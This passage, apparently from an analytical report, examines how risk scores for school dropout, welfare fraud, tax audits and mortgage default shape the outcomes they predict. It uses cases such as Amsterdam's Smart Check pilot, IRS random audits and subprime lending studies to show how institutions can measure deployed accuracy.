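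Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions, which means adding logged scores to a model of the outcome. The model's AUC was 0.863 with the DEWS scores and labels and 0.862 without them. This is weak evidence against an effect, because students with the same features got different scores only because the state retrained DEWS each year, and that variation may not have been random enough.

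They then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and median income. Adding individual data reduced the squared loss by about 10 percent. Of the 11 percent of students the full model rated least likely to graduate, 61 percent graduated, compared with 68 percent for the simpler model's lowest 11 percent. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group raises the statewide rate by the same 0.55 points.

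That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The simpler model also overlooks struggling students in good schools. But it allows schoolwide remedies, such as smaller classes, that can't be assigned using individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that this approach was "much more actionable." The researchers caution that the approach works because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated, and that it may not work elsewhere.

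### A standing random sample

A cutoff provides no information about people far from it. An agency can fill this gap by fully checking a random sample of claims every year, whatever their scores. If a share p of claims are overpaid, estimating that share to within a margin m with 95 percent confidence takes

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

claims. For a share of 5 percent and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is about 1,820. The number is almost the same for an agency with 100,000 claims as for one with 10 million.

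The agency needs a larger sample to estimate what share of all overpaid claims the score flags, because a sample of 1,820 claims contains only about 91 overpaid ones. If the score flags half of all overpaid claims, the agency can estimate that share only to within about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires 384 overpaid claims, and therefore a sample of about 7,700.

To compare two years with true shares a and b, and have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the agency needs

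n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

claims in each year. A fall from 5 to 4 percent requires about 6,700.

Such a sample measures the current model's deployed accuracy for all claimants, including those with low scores. It can't show why the accuracy changed, how accurate another model would be, or how high-scoring claimants would have fared without their phone calls. The burden falls mostly on honest people, since 95 percent of the claimants in this example did nothing wrong. To get its sample, a lender has to approve applicants it would otherwise reject, and it loses money on those who default.

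### Slow responses

The sample has to continue for years because outcomes often arrive late and early results can mislead. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that an institution may learn of fraud only after a manual investigation, and of a default only months after making the loan. Wisconsin had to wait almost five years to find out whether an eighth-grader graduated on time.

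People also take time to learn about a score. Suppose a new fraud score will eventually reduce the share of overpaid claims from 5 to 3 percent, and a quarter of the remaining change happens every three months. The share is 4.5 percent after three months and still about 3.6 percent after a year. Detecting the full change takes about 1,500 claims from before the change and 1,500 from after, while detecting the change in the first three months takes about 28,000 from each period. An agency that checks 1,500 claims after three months will probably detect no change and may wrongly conclude that claimants don't respond to the score.

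### Rollout by office or region

An agency can measure the responses that individual lotteries miss by choosing whole offices at random to use the new score. In the example above, the average overpayment is $500 in offices that don't use the score. In offices that score every claim, it is $360 if news of checks spreads and $520 if tips on avoiding checks spread. The comparison correctly shows that a full launch would reduce the average overpayment by $140 in the first case and increase it by $20 in the second. If the agency also has a third set of offices, each scoring a randomly chosen half of its claims, it can separate the $60 effect on the scored claim from the effect on everyone.

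Comparing offices also shows changes in who applies, provided that the agency counts claims and overpayments per resident. The average overpayment per claim could fall just because eligible people had stopped claiming.

In a staggered rollout, every office eventually gets the score, but a lottery decides the order. Suppose the average overpayment was $500 before the rollout, and a recession raises it to $530 in offices still waiting, while the average in offices using the score falls to $390. Comparing the offices that have started with their own earlier average gives a saving of $110, but comparing them with the waiting offices gives the true saving of $140. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* says that comparing outcomes before and after deployment can support only a coarse decision to keep or drop a particular system. The comparison with waiting offices ends when the last office starts,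 so measuring a slow response to the score requires a long gap between the first and last groups.

If news travels between offices, the agency has to randomize larger regions, and it will have fewer of them. This matters because claims in the same office resemble one another. Let ρ be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between offices. With m claims per office, the number of claims needed grows by a factor of

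1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each office handles 500 claims (m) and the correlation between claims in the same office (ρ) is only 0.01, the required sample grows about sixfold. Detecting a fall from 5 to 4 percent then takes about 40,000 claims per group, or 81 offices, instead of 6,700 claims. Even with unlimited claims per office, the agency would still need about 68 offices per group.

Perdomo and colleagues describe two trials of this kind for dropout warnings. One included 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, and about half of the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failures also fell in this trial. The other trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials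 measured effects on whole schools that the Wisconsin cutoff could not, but they were too short to follow students from the start of high school to graduation.

### Separating the model's effect from outside drift

Comparing randomized groups over the same months removes the effect of a recession, as long as it affects both groups equally. In the retraining example, a weaker economy raised μ from 0.20 to 0.22 and led the lender to infer an ε of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Suppose the lender had randomly assigned borrowers θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.24 after the economy weakened. The best-fitting slopes would be 0.26 and 0.268, and dividing their difference of 0.008 by the 0.04 difference in θ gives the correct ε of 0.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small, the lender would need about 44,000 loans in each group. With θ = 0 and θ = 0.4, it would need only about 440 in each, but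 those borrowers would face much larger differences in price.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for a continuous stream of cases. It divides the cases by one feature and assigns predictions in a checkerboard pattern, regardless of the model's output. An agency might treat small claims as high-risk and large ones as low-risk for a month, then swap the two and keep alternating. If predictions attract or deter similar claims, the numbers of each kind will rise and fall with the pattern. A recession could also bring more large claims, but its effect would not be expected to reverse every month. At the end, a statistical test compares how the numbers changed after correct and incorrect predictions.

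In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the method raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 percent of runs, although the researchers had set the significance level at 1 percent. It often missed weak feedback when each period was short, because people had too little time to react. It also assumes that the reaction appears among cases similar to those that provoked it. If flagging small claims led people to submit large ones, the feedback would be harder to detect. The method also requires giving some claimants predictions unrelated to their actual risk, which is hard to justify when a prediction can delay a payment.

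A third possibility is that nobody's behavior changed and the records are wrong. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Customers may listen less, or a failed database join may record zero activity for people who still listen. They simulated both faults and tried two standard ways of estimating the model's current accuracy without new outcomes. Reweighting old customers to match the new records worked very well when behavior had changed, but after the failed join it did worse than assuming that nothing had happened. The other method, which assumes that outcomes stayed the same while the records changed, did poorly when behavior had changed. Their solution requires monitoring the data pipeline. It doesn't cover changes that the model causes, so an institution still needs a comparison group for those.

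### Is it fair to experiment on loans and benefits?

Random assignment treats people in the same position differently. One borrower pays more interest than another, or one claimant waits longer for money she needs, and usually neither agreed to take part. People with little money are also the least able to cope with a worse outcome or take their business elsewhere.

The main reply is that launching a score without evaluating it is also an intervention, and it affects everybody. In the four cohorts that Perdomo and colleagues studied, about 24,000 students received a high-risk label, and it is still unclear whether the label helped or harmed them. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, on such labels: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."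 Students were also treated unequally without an experiment, because tiny differences in score put nearly identical students on opposite sides of a cutoff.

This reply is convincing when the institution doesn't know which option is better and would otherwise choose one for everyone. Choosing by lottery which offices start first then takes little from anyone, especially if the agency can't train all its staff at once. The reply doesn't justify withholding a benefit that the law guarantees, or charging some borrowers a price that the lender already expects to push them into default. It also doesn't justify a trial too small to detect a plausible effect, because the participants bear the risk and the institution learns almost nothing.

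## Benefit-fraud scoring

A benefit-fraud score estimates the chance that an investigation of a claim would find something wrong, and the agency investigates the claims with the highest scores. Agencies usually build these scores from the files of earlier investigations, so the model learns from the cases staff chose to open and from what they counted as wrongdoing.

### How investigations become labels

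Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 claimants each, and 50 claimants in each receive money they aren't entitled to. Staff investigate 400 people picked at random in the first neighborhood and 100 in the second, and find 20 and 5 wrongful claims. If the agency treats everyone it didn't investigate as honest, its records show four times as much fraud in the first neighborhood. If it then divides next year's 500 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud, staff will again investigate 400 and 100 people and find 20 and 5 wrongful claims, so the records will seem to confirm the score. The records would seem to confirm any other division of the 500 in the same way.

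Training only on investigated files avoids the mistake here, because 5 percent of investigations in each neighborhood find something. If staff had followed tips instead of choosing people at random, training only on those files would not avoid the mistake, because of the selective-labels problem described earlier.

The labels also depend on where investigators draw the line between fraud, honest mistakes and harmless irregularities. Amsterdam trained its model to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy." The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. A model that predicts such a label well may still predict fraud poorly.

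### What a falling hit rate means

After launch, the easiest figure to compute is the hit rate, the share of investigated claims that turn out to be wrongful. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrongful. Its score flags 1,000 claims, staff investigate all of them, and 200 are wrongful. A year later, only 100 of the 1,000 flagged claims are wrongful. The checks may have deterred people, reducing wrongful claims to 300 in total. Or there may still be 500, with more of them going unflagged because people learned which details raise the score.

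| | First year | Later, if fraud fell | Later, if fraud moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims among the 1,000 flagged | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful claims among the other 9,000 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| All wrongful claims | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected in a random sample of 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The hit rate is the same in the last two columns, though the score succeeded in one and failed in the other. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 30 wrongful ones if fraud fell and about 50 if it moved. The likely ranges are 20 to 40 and 37 to 63, so a count of 38 would be consistent with either. Since staff already investigate every flagged claim, the agency can draw all 1,000 from the unflagged claims instead. The likely ranges are then 14 to 31 and 32 to 56, which don't overlap.

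The hit rate could also halve because investigators had less time for each file and missed half the wrongful claims. A random sample wouldn't reveal this if the same hurried staff checked it. They would find about 25 wrongful claims instead of 50, and fraud would seem to have fallen. The agency can detect such a change by slipping some of last year's files into this year's pile and seeing whether staff reach the same verdicts.

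### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of them, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

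The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 were to go to investigators.

The city then tested the model for bias, which can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
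|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the third measure and harder on everyone else by the others. The city decided to equalize the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This measure is also more practical than the fourth because it requires outcomes only for flagged applications, while the fourth requires them for unflagged ones too.

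The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data were investigation-worthy. When those shares differ, reducing the gap between the groups on one measure tends to widen the gap on another.

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and men 14 percent more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

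The city reweighted its training data to correct the model. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files were worth investigating. Counting each of those 60 non-Western files as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 as 1.25 brings the share worth investigating to 50 percent. Weights of 1.11 for the 45 Western files and 0.91 for the other 55 bring the Western share to 50 percent too. A model trained on the weighted files should rely less on inputs that stand in for nationality.

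In the city's tests, the new version wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. It also seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

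The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. Its list of the model's advantages still includes treating groups more equally than the existing process and choosing applications better than staff do, but both statements describe results from before the pilot.

### Why the pilot contradicted the tests

Investigations probably increased because more than half of the training files were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. Suppose the true shares were 50 and 7 percent. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 gives the odds for real applicants, 0.096, so the city would have been investigating people with about a 9 percent chance of warranting investigation. Lighthouse Reports says a higher cutoff could easily have solved this problem,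 but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. The 95 percent interval for the gap of 2.2 percentage points would run from about −1 to 5, which is consistent with no real difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men and 24.4 percent of the women, the interval would just exclude zero. Neither case would be strong evidence of a lasting bias against women. If the city chose its weights using the earlier applications, it may also have corrected for chance patterns in them that were absent in 2023.

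The way staff judged flagged applications could also have changed the results. A flag counts as wrong when an employee decides that the application wasn't worth investigating. These decisions affected real people in the pilot but not in the earlier test. The pilot's errors also resembled those of the caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Perhaps the employees who judged the flagged files were more willing to clear those two groups. That would explain the reversal only if the experts in the earlier test had judged differently.

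The least likely explanation is that applicants changed their behavior in response to the model. The pilot lasted only a few months, and people can't easily change whether they received benefits before or how many addresses the city has on file for them. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 for reasons unrelated to the model. Nobody measured applicants' behavior, so the pilot is evidence that the bias tests failed to predict the model's performance in use, but not that the model changed applicants' behavior.

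The city could have separated these explanations by having caseworkers and the model judge the same applications. The published accounts disagree about whether it did. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which made a comparison impossible. The city would also have needed a random sample of unflagged applications and investigators who didn't know which files the model had flagged.

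### The dispute over stopping

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The officials thought the city had used a small pilot as intended, to find a problem before it affected many people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, also objected that the city was going back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

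The critics had opposed the project before there were any results. The Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, asked it to stop the project in March 2022. The council considered it disproportionate to score everyone because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment by nationality could still leave groups such as migrant women worse off. Lighthouse Reports found a problem of this kind with full-time parents. The first version wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap.

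A longer pilot could have resolved the doubts about small numbers, and perhaps the one about overlapping groups, but not de Zwart's more basic question of whether a city may judge its citizens' future behavior from past data at all. The city estimated that it had spent about 535,000 euros on the project, including a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked what else the money could have paid for.

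### Rotterdam and national systems

Rotterdam used a fraud score from January 2017 to February 2022 and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) says the model had 315 inputs, including language skills, the length of a person's last romantic relationship and caseworkers' opinions of a person's ability to influence others. The city's entry in the official Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says the model didn't process age, but Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model and its list of inputs, says it did.

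Each year, the city investigated an average of 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients, choosing those with the highest scores, then built a new model using data that included the latest results. This is the loop from the two-neighborhood example, although the city also selected people in other ways. According to the register, investigators followed the same procedure however someone had been selected. If one of the other methods selected people at random, comparing its hit rate with the model's would have shown whether the model did better than chance. Experts who examined the system for Lighthouse Reports thought it performed little better than random selection.

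Rotterdam stopped using its scoring model because it couldn't rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for nationality or origin. The model's data were also changing for reasons unrelated to claimants' honesty. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 thesis about Rotterdam, describes how the first contact between caseworker and claimant moved from a personal meeting to an online form. A model that relies on caseworkers' impressions will receive different data after such a change, even if the claimants haven't changed.

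A system can be used for years without anyone learning whether it is sound. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency scored more than 350,000 students on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, to find those wrongly receiving grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting discrimination against students with a non-European background went unnoticed for over ten years. The government apologized in 2024 and announced 61 million euros in compensation. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still rare.

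Other countries have similar gaps. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias, and by June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court. In Denmark, Copenhagen chose to investigate only 13 percent of the cases the national data unit flagged. The results of those investigations are weak evidence about the other 87 percent, and even weaker evidence about people the unit didn't flag.

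The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also collect performance data for as long as a system is in use, and the agencies that use it must monitor how it operates. The original text applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Public authorities have until August 2030 to adapt systems they already use.

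The Act's scope is unclear. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits or to reclaim payments, but a fraud score may be used only to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch register lists Rotterdam's model as high-risk and Amsterdam's only as "impactful." The rule on feedback loops clearly covers a model that updates itself but may not cover one that staff rebuild once a year. The Act also doesn't require random samples, so an agency could monitor its hit rate for years without learning whether fraud had fallen or moved elsewhere.

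### How much audits deter

Research shows that audits can save much more money through deterrence than through recovered payments. Medicare, the American health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, hires private firms to audit hospital stays and reclaim payments for unnecessary ones. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared neighboring hospitals that came under different firms, before and after the program expanded in 2011. Where the share of audited admissions was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted 2 percent fewer patients, and the effect lasted even after the firms audited less. Each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24 to $29.

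About 89 percent of these savings came from admissions that no longer took place. Officials had assessed the program by counting only reclaimed payments, which amount to roughly $3 for each dollar spent. A benefits agency that reports only the overpayments its score uncovers makes the same mistake, because it leaves out savings from claims that people no longer make. But counting all of those missing claims as savings would overstate the benefit if some would have come from people who were entitled to the money.

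To check for this kind of harm, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted from audit any stay spanning two midnights. Patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to stay past a second midnight than those who arrived just before, so they were more likely to face an audit. Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who came after midnight, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This suggests that most of the admissions that hospitals cut had been unnecessary.

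A Danish experiment measured deterrence among individuals. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes how the tax authority selected over 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Kleven and colleagues found that people reported more income after an audit or a letter, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect.

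The deterrent effect was far smaller in Denmark than in Medicare. Shi cites 42 cents of deterrence for each dollar of tax adjustment in Denmark, while her own results imply about $8 for each dollar Medicare reclaimed. Hospitals submit claims all year, and many bought software to check them. Danish taxpayers have less room to respond because third parties report much of their income directly to the tax authority. Benefit claimants may resemble either group or neither, so an agency would have to measure the effect for itself.

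Deterrence also complicates retraining, as help for high-risk borrowers did in the earlier example. A score refitted on returns from the year after the Danish audits would rate the audited people as safer taxpayers, partly because the audits had deterred them.

### Manipulating a poverty score

A published formula can lead to false records, as happened in Colombia. From 1994 to 2003, the country interviewed families about their housing, education and work, and gave each a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance and later for other programs. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analyzed records of about 18 million people and found that a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47 after local officials learned the formula in 1997.

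Camacho and Conover also looked for towns where many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent had scores below 47, and 91 percent had their interviews after 1997. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had mainly changed the answers, not the final score. The jump at 47 was larger in towns with close mayoral elections, where a few grateful voters mattered more, and it seems to have been smaller where more people read newspapers.

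In separate household surveys, where the answers affected nobody's benefits, the same score showed no jump, so a change in the economy cannot have moved families to just below the cutoff. A benefits agency can make this comparison with a modest survey and without changing anyone's treatment. Camacho and Conover add that the manipulation rules out a simple regression discontinuity study at this cutoff.

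Colombia later changed the formula and began checking families' answers against 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma. The checks make it harder to give a false answer, but a family can still change the circumstances it reports.

An experiment in Indonesia tested both kinds of response. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and cell-phone SIM cards to the census of 25 million households that it uses to find poor ones. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues report in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* that six months later, households in those provinces told a separate survey that they had fewer televisions than households elsewhere did. The difference then faded. Television sales and SIM card ownership didn't change. Families seem to have temporarily hidden televisions from interviewers rather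 than gone without them.

The two results are compatible. In Colombia, officials knew the exact formula, handled the data and could win votes by helping families qualify. In Indonesia, households knew only that an interviewer had asked about televisions. Similarly, participants in the Kenyan experiment described earlier gamed the formula much more when they could see it. The Indonesian result is weaker evidence about programs with a well-known cutoff or programs in which local staff gain from a low score. The experiment could also have missed a small change in purchases because Indonesia had only 34 provinces.

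### Random audits

Tax agencies have long used random audits to find out what their targeted audits miss. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains how the American Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the two kinds separate. Each year the IRS draws a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns from groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It also audits returns that look suspicious, concentrating on specific issues. It uses only the random audits to estimate how much income individuals fail to report and to train the score that picks suspicious returns.

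Training a score on a representative sample, as the IRS does, breaks the loop in which its selections become its training data. Amsterdam and Rotterdam instead trained their models on people whom staff or an earlier model had selected. The IRS has been cutting its sample, however, and is under pressure to cut it further. The British government also reviews random samples of benefit claims each year to estimate fraud and error.

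Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, ask whether one set of audits can do both jobs. Their method gives risky returns a higher chance of selection but leaves every return some chance. It then weights each audit result by the inverse of that return's probability of selection, as in the payment-plan example.

In the hit-rate example, the agency can carry out 1,000 investigations. Suppose it picks 500 claims at random from the 1,000 flagged and 500 from the other 9,000. A flagged claim has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each wrongful one found counts as 2. Any other claim has a 1 in 18 chance, so each wrongful one found counts as 18. If fraud has moved, the agency will find about 50 wrongful claims in the flagged group and 22 in the rest, which gives an estimated total of about 500 (50 × 2 + 22 × 18).

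| How the agency picks 1,000 claims | Wrongful claims found, if fraud fell or moved | Estimate of all wrongful claims, if fraud fell or moved |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged claims | 100 or 100 | None |
| 500 flagged and 500 others | 61 or 72 | 300 ± 115 or 500 ± 160 |
| At random | 30 or 50 | 300 ± 100 or 500 ± 130 |

The mixed design finds more wrongful claims than a random sample but estimates the total somewhat less precisely. Henderson and colleagues use a more refined version that sorts tax returns into groups by predicted adjustment, selects a group at random with higher odds for groups with higher average risk, and then picks a random return from that group. A single setting shifts the selection toward high-risk returns or toward an even spread.

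The test used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later. The revenue figures are totals for the whole period.

| Method | Revenue | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted adjustment first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
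| Mixed, favoring risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Mixed, more even | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

An agency that always audited the most suspicious returns would collect the most money, though the differences among the first three methods are within the margin of error. It would have to estimate total underreporting from a model fitted to the returns it chose to audit, and that estimate would be off by 16 percent on average, or about $70 billion on the official tax gap of $441 billion. The mixed designs collect more than three times as much as random audits, and their estimates have almost no systematic error, but a single year's estimate typically misses the true value by a quarter to a third.

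In this simulation, taxpayers had already filed their returns, so they could not react to a change in how the IRS chooses audits. Henderson and colleagues mention that a real agency would have to consider how audit policy affects evasion. If that effect were as large as the one Shi measured in Medicare, it would matter far more than the $3 million that separates the first three methods.

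## Credit scoring

Lenders keep fuller records than benefits agencies. They know the price each borrower paid and, within a year or two, who defaulted, and a few have set prices at random. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of several channels from the first section. The estimates come from different countries and kinds of loan, but they suggest that prices affect default fairly weakly and that changes in how lenders choose borrowers can affect it much more.

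### Subprime lenders and soft information

Hard information about a mortgage applicant is information a lender can document for an outsider, such as her FICO score (a standard American credit score) and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value). Soft information is information the lender can't document for an outsider, such as a loan officer's suspicion that the applicant is about to lose her job or that the appraiser inflated the home's value.

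Gathering soft information takes time, and a lender has much less reason to do it if it sells its loans than if it keeps them, because the investors who buy the loans bear the losses and can base their price only on what they can verify.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical hard information, but 80 of them have a 5 percent chance of default and 20 have a 50 percent chance. A lender that identifies and refuses the 20 has a default rate of 5 percent, while a lender that lends to all 100 has a default rate of 14 percent. A statistical model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 5 percent for the second lender's too, because the hard information is the same.

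Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this pattern in about 2.9 million American subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Over those years, the share of subprime loans that lenders securitized (pooled and sold to investors) rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. The figures in this section are from the January 2009 draft. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) describes the same pattern and adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

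The researchers first checked whether lenders had come to rely more on hard information. The FICO score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. Borrowers with the same score also paid increasingly similar rates, especially those with scores below 600, for whom soft information matters most.

They then used loans from 1997 to 2000 to fit a model that predicted default within two years. Its inputs were the score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the loan type and how much of the borrower's finances the lender had documented. They applied the model to later loans without refitting it.

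| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Borrowers' average FICO score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2004, and the model's predicted default rate fell by half, but the actual rate fell only slightly. The model also became worse at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, and its errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

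### House prices or lenders?

A default model can fail for many reasons, so Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on years when securitization was still low. They fitted a model to the earliest loans with little documentation and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. Its predictions were off by about 1 percentage point, against actual default rates of 11 to 12 percent, and the errors were not statistically significant, so such models didn't always fail. However, the placebo test covered only the next year's loans, while the main test went up to six years ahead.

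Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, can't account for the early errors, because American house prices were not below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. For the loans from 2005 and 2006, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the next two years, which no lender could have known.

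| Mean error in points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with actual house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

After controlling for house prices, about half of the refitted model's error remained. That was only a quarter to a third of the original model's error, but some of the reduction came from refitting. By 2005, the newer data already reflected several years of heavy securitization, so refitting also removed part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

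They also compared loans by documentation. Full documentation covers a borrower's job, income and assets, which leaves less for a loan officer to find out. Among 2006 loans, refitted models underpredicted default by 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation and by 9.8 points for those with full documentation. Both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same zip codes, so local house prices should have affected both. But borrowers who couldn't or wouldn't document their income may also have been more vulnerable to a fall in prices.

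Interest rates among borrowers with the same score moved closer together. This is evidence against another explanation, that securitization made funding cheaper and so let lenders profitably accept riskier borrowers. If lenders had still known who was risky, they would have charged those borrowers more, and rates at the same score would have spread out.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, challenge the explanation based on securitization. Using records of millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, they fitted a model to each year's loans and tested it on every other year's. A model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37 percent for home purchases and 52 percent for refinancing. When they used the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment rates, the predictions were still 12 percent too low for home purchases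 and 32 percent too low for refinancing.

Default models kept failing after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. A model fitted to 2009 loans, again given perfect information about the later economy, overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42 percent for purchases and 52 percent for refinancing. Random forests, a more flexible machine-learning method, usually did worse than the standard logistic regression. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how a borrower's features relate to later events that trigger default, such as falling house prices.

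Their results show that a default model can fail badly without any change in securitization, but not that lenders' behavior was unimportant before 2007. In both studies, accounting for later economic conditions removes roughly 40 to 70 percent of the error on loans made just before the crash. The rest could come from lenders checking less, or from changes in borrowers' expectations or circumstances that the models omit. Neither study observed what loan officers did, so the evidence for a loss of soft information is indirect. The best evidence is the comparison by documentation and the narrowing of interest rates.

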